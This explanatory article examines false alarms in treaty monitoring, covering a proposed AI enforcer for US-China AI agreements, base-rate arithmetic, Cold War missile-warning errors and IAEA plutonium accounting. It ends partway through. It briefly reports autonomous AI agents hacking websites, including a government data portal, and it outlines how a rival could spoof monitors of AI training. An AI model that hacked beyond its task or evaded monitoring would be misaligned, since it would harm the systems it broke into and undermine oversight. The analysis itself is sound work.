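# False alarms and mistaken enforcement by automated treaty-monitoring systems

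## What an automated treaty monitor does, and why most of its alarms can be false

An automated treaty monitor is a system of sensors and software that detects possible breaches of an international agreement. Parts of such systems have run for decades. Networks of seismometers record the tremors that a secret nuclear explosion would cause, and cameras and seals at nuclear plants show whether anyone has moved uranium or plutonium. People interpret the results, and governments decide how to respond. Some proposals for future agreements on artificial intelligence would automate more of that work. They involve an AI enforcer, a system that judges whether a party has broken a treaty and can start or carry out a penalty, such as a trade sanction or the remote shutdown of AI chips.

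No AI enforcer exists, so we can only infer its likely errors from evidence in related fields: missile-warning systems, inspections under nuclear, test-ban and chemical-weapons treaties, government agencies that automated their penalties, and the first trials of instruments meant to detect AI training.

Monitoring means collecting data, verification means judging from the data whether a party has complied, and enforcement means imposing a consequence for a breach. A false alarm, or false positive, is a signal of a breach when there was none. Mistaken enforcement means penalizing a party for a breach it did not commit. Most false alarms need not lead to mistaken enforcement. A technician can check a faulty meter reading in an hour, but if nobody checks it, a country may lose its access to computing power.

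### Where the US-China talks stand

A treaty on advanced AI between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, would be an obvious use for such a monitor, but that treaty does not exist either. In September 2026 presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The dialogue was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*; "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. War on the Rocks (2026) noted that neither the dialogue nor the channel comes with verification or enforcement. It classed both as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow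 set up in 1963. Governments can easily drop such measures. In 2023, for example, Russia announced that it would stop sharing data on its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep a human involved in any major military operation that uses AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA, the US international broadcaster, reported that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and the two have yet to decide which operations count as major. Trump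 told reporters the same day that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but he did not describe their content, timing or application, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The dialogue's own November round was a separate event. Both sides had confirmed it for the 27th, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, but its outcome is unconfirmed. The expected agenda shows that the talks are at an early stage. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by the Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天, listed a shared definition of "major risk" and rules for which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and with what consequence for a government that fails to report. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China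 should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The word "incident" had no agreed meaning. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether it covered a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

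Researchers have proposed going further. In November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) described three complementary approaches to checking AI commitments in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. They add that the mechanisms "vary in maturity" and that practical arrangements will require more research, testing, and work with public authorities and industry.

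### From the sensor to the appeal

Any verified agreement would need several steps between a treaty rule and a penalty, and an error can enter at each one. Suppose a treaty caps the size of AI training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model from data. No instrument can measure "a run above the cap", so somebody must first turn the rule into what Shih and colleagues call a concrete, checkable claim, for instance that no data centre draws electricity in a certain steady pattern for more than ten days. The claim will not match the rule in every case, so a state can comply with the treaty and still set off the monitor.

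Sensor faults can also cause false alarms. Meters drift, clocks slip and cables break. A missing reading is hard to interpret because, from a distance, a broken data link looks much the same as an operator deliberately disconnecting the sensor.

Software then compares the readings with a threshold and raises an alarm when they cross it. Even when every instrument works perfectly, some compliant sites will cross the threshold by chance, because electricity use varies from day to day. A threshold that is harder to cross produces fewer false alarms but misses more breaches, so the right setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

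A person or an AI system has to interpret each alarm. The most common mistake is to treat a real signal with an innocent cause as a violation. For example, a meter may correctly record that a site drew power in the pattern of a large training run, when the load came from a weather simulation. Checking the meter again would not reveal this, so the interpreter has to find out what the machines were doing.

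A different mistake occurs when the alarm is correct but the interpreter reads too much into it. For example, an operator might file a declaration two days late, or a permitted run might exceed the cap by one per cent because a job took longer than planned. Both are breaches in the strict sense, but neither is evidence of a plan to cheat. If a state was penalised for secret training because of a late form, the enforcement was mistaken, since the state did not commit the breach it was punished for.

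Automated interpretation adds its own errors. War on the Rocks mentions an AI-generated intelligence report with false content that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during American military operations against Iran. The report came from intelligence work rather than treaty monitoring, and a single sentence without details is weak evidence for any general claim. But the incident illustrates how an error in interpretation, once written up as a report, reaches people who cannot see the underlying data.

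Even when a breach is proven, it may be unclear who committed it. A data centre may be in one country, belong to a company from another and rent its machines to customers from a third. This arrangement is common enough that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese customers who rent computing power abroad, The Straits Times reported. A monitor that watches buildings would attribute a customer's forbidden run to the host state. Attribution is even harder when software does things its owner didn't intend. The American company OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that its autonomous agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, said that if such agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear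 how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

A rival may also cause a false alarm on purpose. If a treaty attaches a heavy penalty to a certain signal, anyone who can produce that signal on another state's premises can get that state punished with little effort. The rival might tamper with the meter, feed false readings into the data link, or rent capacity at the target's data centre and run a suspicious job there. Trials of the instrument can't be used to estimate how often this will happen, because that depends on who wants the accused state punished and how badly.

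After interpretation, some body issues a finding that a breach has or has not occurred. Much of the evidence will be ambiguous, neither establishing nor excluding a breach. The body may wrongly treat it as proof of guilt, perhaps because the accused government declined to open a military site to inspectors. Governments decline such requests for many reasons, including to protect secrets about things the treaty does not cover.

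Even when the finding is right, the penalty can hit the wrong machines or do irreversible harm. An appeal is meant to catch errors that earlier checks missed, but it can do so only if the appeal body can examine the evidence and rules before the damage is complete. The accusing side may want to hide that evidence to protect its methods.

Under existing treaties, different people carry out these steps, often over months, and each handover gives someone a chance to notice a mistake. An AI enforcer could go from sensor reading to penalty in seconds. That speed would help against a breach that would otherwise end before a committee met, but it would also remove the chance for someone to phone the site and ask about the weather simulation. How much that matters depends on the number of false alarms.

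### Counting the alarms

Three quantities determine what share of alarms are false. The false-alarm probability is the chance that a test flags a compliant party, and it is hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies per test, per day or per site. The detection probability is the chance that the test flags a real breach of a given size; smaller breaches are harder to detect. The base rate is how common real breaches are among the cases tested.

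The imaginary treaty covers 500 data centres, and each site's electricity record is tested once a day. In this example, the false-alarm probability is 0.1% per site per day, the detection probability is 90%, and the base rate is one breach in every 10,000 site-days, where a site-day is one site on one day. These figures are invented to make the arithmetic easy. Researchers began to measure real detectors of AI training only in 2026.

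A year of testing covers 500 × 365 = 182,500 site-days. Breaches occur on about 18 of them, and the test catches about 16. The sites are compliant on the other 182,482, and the test wrongly flags one in a thousand of these, which makes about 182 false alarms. So the monitor raises roughly 199 alarms a year, of which about 16, or 8%, are true. Statisticians call this percentage the positive predictive value.

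In symbols, with *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection probability and *f* for the false-alarm probability:

share of alarms that are true = (*d* × *b*) ÷ (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The result surprises people because they confuse the test's accuracy on compliant sites with the chance that an alarm is true. The test is right about a compliant site 99.9% of the time, but an accused government wants to know what proportion of accused sites are guilty. Lawyers call this confusion the prosecutor's fallacy. Here compliant site-days outnumber breaches by about ten thousand to one, so false alarms on a thousandth of the compliant site-days outnumber true alarms on nine-tenths of the breaches.

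An enforcer that penalized every alarm would impose about 182 mistaken penalties and 16 deserved ones a year. If human reviewers caught 95% of the false alarms, about nine mistaken penalties would remain. Each fully compliant site has a 31% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and a fully compliant state with fifty sites should expect about 18 false alarms a year.

Catching more breaches barely raises the share of alarms that are true. Even a test that caught every breach would raise it only from 8% to 9%, whereas cutting the false-alarm probability tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise it to 47%. For half of the alarms to be true at this base rate, the false-alarm probability must be about 9 in 100,000. By a standard rule of thumb, if a test raises no false alarm in *n* trials, one can be 95% confident that its false-alarm probability is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that it is below 9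 in 100,000 therefore takes some 33,000 trials without a false alarm, which means testing all 500 sites daily for 67 days while all of them are known to be compliant. Any false alarm along the way lengthens the trial.

The base rate of cheating is the least certain number in the calculation, because nobody knows how often states would cheat on a treaty that does not yet exist. If there were one breach in every 1,000 site-days, 47% of alarms would be true, but if there were one in every 100,000, fewer than 1% would be. A monitor that deters cheating also lowers the base rate, so the more cheating it deters, the larger the proportion of its alarms that are false.

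Treating every site as equally suspect is somewhat unfair. If inspectors have good reason to think that one site is a hundred times likelier than average to be in breach, the same alarm there is true about 90% of the time. Investigators use this reasoning daily, and it is sound, but only if the suspicion is well founded. Inspectors who suspect a site because of earlier alarms from the same meter are counting one piece of evidence twice. If their suspicion rests on dislike of the government concerned, unpopular states will face penalties on evidence that would not be enough to penalise their neighbours.

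A forbidden training run might last for weeks, so one option is to wait for alarms on two consecutive days at the same site before acting. This would filter out random errors, but not those caused by faulty instruments or long-running innocent activity. If all false alarms were random, two in a row at a compliant site would occur about once in five and a half years across the whole system, and a breach would still set off alarms on both days 81% of the time. But a meter that misreads on Monday will probably misread on Tuesday, and a weather simulation can run for a month.

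### What a second source adds

Removing those errors takes independent confirmation, meaning evidence from a second source that would not fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose that each electricity alarm now triggers a check on data traffic between the site's chips, which detects 90% of violations and falsely flags 1% of compliant sites. On its own, the traffic check is much worse than the electricity test because it flags compliant sites ten times as often. But if its errors are independent, it confirms only 1% of the false electricity alarms and 90% of the true ones. About two false alarms and 15 true ones remain each year, and the share that are true rises to 89%.

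The monitor misses a few more breaches when both tests must flag one, because the combined detection probability falls to 81%. For most penalties that tradeoff looks worthwhile, but this depends entirely on the two tests being independent, as the table shows.

| Check after an electricity alarm | False alarms left per year | True alarms left per year | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
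| No further check | 182.5 | 16.4 | 8% |
| Traffic test with independent errors | 1.8 | 14.8 | 89% |
| Traffic test misled by the same cause in a tenth of the false alarms | 19.9 | 14.8 | 43% |
| Traffic test that fails for the same reasons every time | 182.5 | 16.4 | 8% |

In the last case, the traffic test always agrees with the electricity test, so it confirms every false alarm. The case where the tests share a tenth of their errors matters more, because it is closer to what a designer might build. Even though nine in ten of the electricity test's false alarms have causes that don't affect the traffic test, the share of alarms that are true is less than half of what it would be if the tests' errors were fully independent.

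Two instruments that measure different things can be wrong for the same reason. They may share a power supply, a clock or a data link. The same innocent activity may also mislead both. A weather simulation that looks like a training run on the electricity meter may also look like one in the data traffic, because both kinds of job keep thousands of processors exchanging results.

Operators can check whether the two tests' errors are independent by counting joint alarms during a period of known compliance. If the errors are independent, both tests should flag the same compliant site on the same day about once in 100,000 site-days, or roughly twice a year across 500 sites. Twenty joint alarms in a year would reveal a shared cause, which the operators could then look for. A treaty body would need this trial period before anyone attached penalties to the alarms, and again whenever the sites installed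 new kinds of machine.

No trial period protects against a planted alarm, because a rival who knows there are two tests will try to trigger both. The rival may not need to falsify anything. If it rents machines at the target's data centre and runs a forbidden training job on them, the meter and the traffic sensor will both give correct readings, as will any other instrument monitoring the building. Clearing the host state would require a different kind of evidence, such as the rental contract and the record of who paid.

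## False alarms in nuclear missile warning

The United States and the Soviet Union learned the importance of checking warnings of nuclear attack against a second source. Each built satellites and radars to detect enemy missiles early enough to fire back. These systems didn't monitor treaties, but their computers turned sensor readings into alarms much as a treaty-monitoring system would, and officers decided what the alarms meant. Many alarms were false, and documents and testimony that have since emerged show where some of the errors came from.

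### Sunlight over Montana, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Oko, the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. A siren sounded and a screen displayed the word "launch". The computer reported one intercontinental missile on its way from the United States, then four more.

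Oko's sensors detected infrared light from the hot exhaust of rising missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds also contains infrared and can be mistaken for a missile. Soviet designers therefore put the satellites in elongated orbits from which they viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle. Light from the ground then had to cross so much air that the atmosphere absorbed much of it.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out how this design could have caused a false alarm. The satellite on watch was near the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 kilometres up, and a straight line from it through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana led to the sun. Clouds high above the base would have had little air around them to absorb the light. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, so little reaches any one point. But near the autumn equinox the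 sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that the clouds acted as mirrors, reflecting sunlight to the satellite. As different clouds caught the light, the computer would have counted new launches.

The three outside analysts called their explanation a guess and did not know whether there was high cloud over Malmstrom at that hour. A later investigation also blamed sunlight reflected off cloud tops, according to a Washington Post report cited in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022), so the general cause is better established than the exact geometry.

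Petrov had to judge the alarm without any of this. According to *Nuclear false alarm* (Physics Today, 2016), he doubted it mainly because it showed only five missiles, too few for a real American first strike, which would have used a barrage to cripple the Soviet Union. He also distrusted the satellites. The ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes after the satellites did, showed nothing.

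He had grounds for that distrust. Oko had entered service only recently, 12 of its satellites had already failed, and Petrov, an engineer, had spent several weeks debugging its main computer, according to the London think tank Chatham House. The computer gave its warning the highest reliability rating, which made him more suspicious, because he thought the system could not reach that rating in those conditions. He checked other Oko satellites, and their readings matched. The match was weak confirmation, because satellites of the same design can share a fault. It is also hard to reconcile with the mirror explanation, which depends on the position of one satellite, so one of the two accounts may be incomplete. Petrov later put the odds that the attack was real at fifty-fifty.

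Accounts differ on what Petrov told his superiors. In Chatham House's version, which relies mainly on his published interviews, he reported a false alarm. Sweeney writes that he decided not to notify his superiors. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Soviet False Alarm Incident and Able Archer 83* (2022), he broke protocol by waiting for corroboration. Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have gone to the Soviet General Staff automatically, because his later account suggests that officers there were calling him for information. If so, he was advising people who already knew of the alarm, and he was not the only barrier between the computer and the Soviet leadership.

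Petrov could relax only once the missiles should have landed and had not, which took about 23 minutes according to Sweeney. He believed that any of his fellow officers would have reported an attack. Nobody can test that, but three weeks earlier Soviet officers had made a fatal misjudgement, with people in charge at every step. A Korean airliner strayed into Soviet airspace while an American surveillance plane was waiting nearby to observe a missile test. Radar operators lost the American plane, picked up the airliner and confused the two. A fighter pilot reported that the aircraft had flashing lights, but his controllers ordered him to fire, and all 269 people aboard died.

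### How often American alarms were false

American warning data went to four command posts: NORAD, a joint US-Canadian command that judged whether North America was under attack; Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers; the Pentagon's main command centre; and its alternate centre in Maryland. When a sensor picked up something unusual, officers at the four posts held a conference call known as a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers and started protective steps, such as preparing command aircraft for take-off. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president.

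Two senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, published the official counts:

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conference, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conference | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conference | 0 | 0 |

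No attack came, so every alarm was false. The 147 calls about possible threats are a better count of false warnings, averaging about one every four days, because most of the routine calls concerned changes to the sensors or heat sources that nobody thought threatening. The table leaves out computer faults that sent false data. NORAD kept no record of those before June 1980, but its spokesmen estimated two or three a year.

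Real objects caused two of the four threat assessment conferences. In October 1979 a radar misidentified a rocket body falling out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile. In March 1980 Soviet forces fired four missiles in a training exercise near the Kuril Islands. Odom (1980), the military assistant to President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, noted in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the possible paths of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

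The other two conferences, in November 1979 and on 3 June 1980, followed errors inside NORAD's computer systems. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors, lists a fifth conference on 6 June 1980. That is probably a mistake, because according to a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), officers kept the alarm from reaching that level.

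### The simulated attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at all four command posts showed a mass Soviet missile attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, staff were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the live warning display. The collection corrects newspaper reports that someone at NORAD had loaded a training tape into the live system. NORAD could not reproduce the failure, and its commander was unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

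Missile crews went on heightened alert, bomber crews went to their planes, and at least ten fighters took off. The president's airborne command post also took off, without the president. Petrov's kind of reasoning would not have exposed this error, because the simulation was realistic. The screens showed the unmistakable signs of an all-out attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Four command posts saw the same thing, but this did not confirm the attack because they all had the same false data. After six minutes, leaders decided against retaliation because the satellites had not confirmed any missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

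NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing but had not received the money. After the alarm it got a separate test centre, which GAO reported cost $16 million.

Five days after the alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, had argued for a milder answer. He thought the Soviet concern was reasonable and that his own government had become complacent about false alerts.

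Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, received a call in the middle of the night about 2,200 incoming missiles. He was a minute away from phoning the president when his assistant, William Odom, called back to report that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive places the call during the November 1979 alarm, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980.

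### The computer chip of June 1980

A faulty 46-cent chip probably caused the alarm of 3 June 1980. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to test the lines. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles, and the chip changed some of the zeros to twos at random. At about 2:26 a.m., Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft and told them to start the engines.

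Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. But recognising the false alarm did not cancel the procedures it had started, and the alert went on for about half an hour. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, and the conference triggered its usual protective steps. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no attack.

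NORAD then ran the same equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. On 6 June the false missiles reappeared, and bomber crews again went to their planes and started engines. The recurrence is good evidence that the fault lay in that equipment. The evidence that the chip itself was at fault is slightly weaker, because Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the chip fail again in tests.

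Officers at NORAD had been unable to see what their own computers were sending to the other command posts, so a display of outgoing messages was added. NORAD also changed the line check so that it no longer looked like an attack warning. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to launching nuclear weapons, because people had correctly judged the data at each step. But GAO officials testified to Congress in 1985 that the false warnings had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". According to a summary of the testimony in GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, false events were still occurring.

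### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It was larger than earlier Norwegian rockets, and on radar it resembled the Trident missiles carried by American submarines. Operators at the Olenegorsk radar station in northern Russia reported it as a possible nuclear attack. Their equipment was working properly, but they did not know about the launch.

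Norway had sent Russia a letter about the launch a month earlier, giving the launch site, the dates and the expected impact areas. In one account the Russian Foreign Ministry failed to pass the letter on to the military, and in another the letter got lost in the post, according to Chatham House. A copy of the letter at the radar station would probably have solved this problem, unlike a better radar.

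Accounts also disagree on how far the alert went. Several scholars say President Boris Yeltsin received the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch within minutes. In another version, officials staged that scene the next day to show that Russia's forces were ready. Russia did not retaliate. Official documents are scarce, so it is uncertain how long the alert lasted and what ended it.

### Two kinds of sensor

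The main technical safeguard in American missile warning is dual phenomenology, the principle that two kinds of sensor detecting different physical effects should agree before anyone concludes that an attack is under way. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's motor soon after launch, and radars later track the missile itself. Sunlight on clouds may trigger an infrared sensor, but it does not produce a moving object on radar, so the radar provides independent confirmation, like the traffic test in the data-centre example.

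However, an officer who waited for the radars to confirm a satellite warning gave up much of the extra time the satellites were built to provide. Soviet radars gave the leadership perhaps 15 minutes to decide, and the Oko satellites were supposed to extend that to about 30, according to Forden and colleagues.

The safeguard also works only if people can compare the sensors directly. The 1979 and 1980 errors arose in the computers that processed or transmitted the sensors' results. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon could catch the 1980 error because they received some satellite and radar data directly, as well as NORAD's analysis. But Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack, without comparing the direct data with NORAD's analysis. After June 1980 his instructions were to compare them first under most conditions.

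A second sensor's failure to detect a breach is evidence that none occurred only if the sensor would have detected a real one. In 1995 Russia's early-warning satellites were monitoring missile fields in the continental United States, so they probably could not have ruled out a launch from a submarine near Norway.

The year after Petrov's alarm, the Soviet Union apparently added a backup satellite in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. Positioned over the eastern Atlantic, it viewed the American missile fields from a very different angle. Forden and colleagues calculated that at any moment at least one of the two views would be free of reflected sunlight. This safeguard addressed the known cause of the 1983 alarm, but it was narrower than adding a different type of sensor. An error in a computer that processed data from both satellites could still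 have misled the officers.

### Minutes for missiles, weeks for treaties

Missile-warning officers had to decide very quickly. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one fired from a submarine may take much less. After a false report of a submarine launch off Oregon, Odom told Brzezinski that he had wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*. Moscow had a hotline to Washington in 1983 but did not use it. Most treaty breaches last much longer than a missile's flight, so a treaty body could send a technician and ask the accused government for an explanation before it imposed a penalty.

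The time limit also had an advantage, since Petrov learned within half an hour that he was right because no missiles landed. No comparable event would clear a state accused of secretly training an AI model. If inspectors find no trace of the run, the accuser can claim that the operator deleted the evidence, and the dispute may go on for years.

Petrov's best argument would not apply to treaty monitoring either. Starting a nuclear war with five missiles made little sense, but a state that wanted to cheat on a treaty would have good reason to start small. Podvig (2002) concluded in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* that the Russian system could apparently detect a massive attack but could not be relied upon to detect individual launches. A treaty monitor with the same weakness would miss many of the breaches it was meant to find. A more sensitive one would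 raise more false alarms, and officials could not dismiss them just because the suspected breach was small.

Some breaches could happen nearly as fast as a missile attack. For example, someone might copy a trained model out of a data centre in a few hours, and a treaty body that waited a week would be too late to stop it. The case for automatic action is stronger there, but only for a temporary block on the transfer, which the treaty body could lift if the alarm proved false. It doesn't justify automatic sanctions, because the treaty body could impose those just as well a week later.

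## False alarms in nuclear material accounting

Nuclear inspectors have more time than missile-warning officers had. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is linked to the United Nations, checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert uranium or plutonium from civilian plants to bombs. It relies mainly on accounting, supported by cameras and seals. Each plant's operator keeps records of its nuclear material, and inspectors compare these records with what is in the plant.

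Plutonium may arrive at a plant in used fuel, move through the process dissolved in acid and leave as powder, and some of it sticks to the equipment. Operators have to measure it at each stage, and every measurement has a small error. The plant's books therefore almost never balance, even when no material has been diverted, so inspectors need a rule for deciding when a discrepancy is large enough to investigate.

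### Balancing the books

The operator starts with the opening stock, adds receipts, and subtracts shipments and the closing stock. The remainder is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 4,000 kg, ships 3,950 kg (including waste), and has 530 kg left at the end. Its MUF is 20 kg. Either 20 kg has gone somewhere, or the measurements are off by that much in total. MUF can also be negative, which means the plant seems to have gained plutonium.

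Random measurement errors mostly cancel over many batches, because a scale reads a little high for one batch and a little low for the next. Systematic errors accumulate. If a technician calibrates an instrument 1% too high, every batch reads 1% too high until someone recalibrates the instrument. At a plant that receives 8,000 kg a year in 100 batches of 80 kg, a random error of 1% per batch adds up to about 8 kg over the year, but a systematic error of 1% adds up to 80 kg, and measuring more batches does not reduce it.

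The standard deviation measures the typical size of the combined error. If nothing is missing, about two-thirds of balances fall within one standard deviation of zero, and about 95% within two. According to *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, by Burr, Bonner and colleagues, the accounting system raises an alarm when MUF exceeds *k* standard deviations, with *k* usually between 2 and 3. If the test checks only for losses, a *k* of 2 gives a false-alarm probability of 2.3% per balance, and a *k* of 3 gives 0.13%. A *k* of 1.65 gives 5%, the figure in the IAEA's planning goals.

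In *Material Accountability and Its Verification*, Avenhaus and Nakicenovic (1975) calculated the measurement errors at a plant near Buffalo, New York, that extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel. Over six months, the standard deviation of MUF was 4.1 kg. About nine-tenths of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) came from measuring what entered the plant and the plutonium product that left it, so more careful stocktaking would hardly have reduced the error.

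### The inspectors' own measurements

An operator who wanted to steal plutonium could take it and hope that the loss looked like measurement error. He could instead falsify the records so that the books still balanced. Material unaccounted for (MUF) would then look normal, because it is calculated from the operator's own figures.

To catch falsified records, inspectors measure a random sample of items and compare the results with the operator's. They test each sampled item separately and also calculate the D statistic, which is the average difference between the two sets of measurements multiplied by the total number of items. Suppose inspectors measure 20 of the 200 cans in a store. If the operator's figures average 0.05 kg per can higher than theirs, D is 200 × 0.05 = 10 kg, an estimate of how much the operator has overstated the contents of the whole store.

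D needs an alarm threshold too, typically three times its standard deviation. If the random error in each comparison is 0.05 kg and the systematic error is 0.01 kg, the standard deviation of D is 3 kg, so a D of 10 kg would raise an alarm. If the inspectors measured all 200 cans, the standard deviation would fall only to 2.1 kg, because their instrument would have the same calibration error for every can.

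An alarm on D does not show whose measurements are wrong. The operator may have falsified the records, or either side may have a badly calibrated instrument. Inspectors often use portable detectors that measure radiation from outside the container, and these are usually less accurate than the operator's laboratory analysis. A compliant operator can therefore come under suspicion because of a fault in the inspectors' equipment.

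Using both tests also increases the number of false alarms. If each has a 5% false-alarm probability and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them flags a compliant plant is 9.75%. To keep the total at 5%, each test's false-alarm probability must be about 2.5%. The errors are not strictly independent, because both tests use the operator's data, but Avenhaus and Nakicenovic found that this made little practical difference in their example.

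### How much plutonium a large plant could lose

The IAEA plans its inspections around a significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. For plutonium it is 8 kg. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurement error has a standard deviation of 1%, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

At a 5% false-alarm probability, the alarm threshold for this plant is 1.65 × 80 = 132 kg. A loss of 132 kg would raise an alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to push MUF below the threshold as above it. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the loss must be another 1.65 standard deviations larger, for a total of about 3.3 standard deviations. That is 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

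A different threshold changes both the number of false alarms and the smallest loss that the test reliably detects:

| Alarm threshold | False-alarm probability per yearly balance | Smallest loss detected with 95% probability | In significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 kg | 16% | 212 kg | 26 |
| 132 kg | 5% | 263 kg | 33 |
| 160 kg | 2.3% | 292 kg | 36 |
| 240 kg | 0.13% | 372 kg | 46 |

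No threshold in the table comes close to 8 kg, or one significant quantity. If somebody took that much over the year, the chance of an alarm at the 132 kg threshold would rise only from 5% to about 6%. A threshold low enough to detect the loss 95% of the time would also raise an alarm in 94% of the years when nothing was missing. Only better measurements would help. To detect the loss 95% of the time with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the standard deviation would have to fall from 80 kg to about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the plutonium handled.

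Real plants have the same problem. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, cited a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in Japan, which would extract plutonium from used fuel. Miller put the smallest detectable loss at 246 kg a year. Smaller plants can detect smaller losses but can still miss the goal. Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, described a plant that handles 100 significant quantities a year with an error of 0.5%. By the same arithmetic, a yearly test there would detect the loss of one significant quantity about 64% of the time.

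### The IAEA's detection goals

The 8 kg figure is one of several numerical goals that an IAEA advisory group of technical experts proposed in 1977. The others include a detection probability of 90 to 95%, a false-alarm probability of 5%, and a time limit of one month for detecting the loss of plutonium already separated from used fuel. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005), the experts described the numbers as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and the IAEA accepted them on that basis. Failing to meet them is therefore not a breach by the plant or its government.

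Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, wrote that the IAEA once acknowledged that large plants could not meet the 8 kg goal. The agency instead used a looser target based on what measurements at a given plant could detect, calculated with the same factor of about 3.3 standard deviations. It left that target out of its 1991 inspection criteria. Some people saw this as a move to a stricter standard, but Lyman suspected that the omission hid how poorly accounting performed.

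The IAEA's statisticians accept the technical part of the criticism. Bonner and colleagues, most of whom worked at the agency, wrote that plants with a large throughput cannot reduce their errors enough. The dispute is about the implications. Cochran concluded that countries without nuclear weapons should not have reprocessing plants of pilot scale or larger. He also argued that the significant quantity for plutonium should be about eight times smaller, which would widen the gap. Defenders can point out that a thief would also have to get past cameras, seals and inspectors. But according to Burr and colleagues, the detection probability of measures such as smart cameras is difficult to quantify, so it is unclear how much of the gap they close.

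Lyman also proposed accepting more false alarms, as airline passengers did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That would help a plant whose measurement error is close to the detection goal. But at the 8,000 kg plant, even a 50% false-alarm probability would reduce the smallest reliably detected loss only to 132 kg.

### Testing every month

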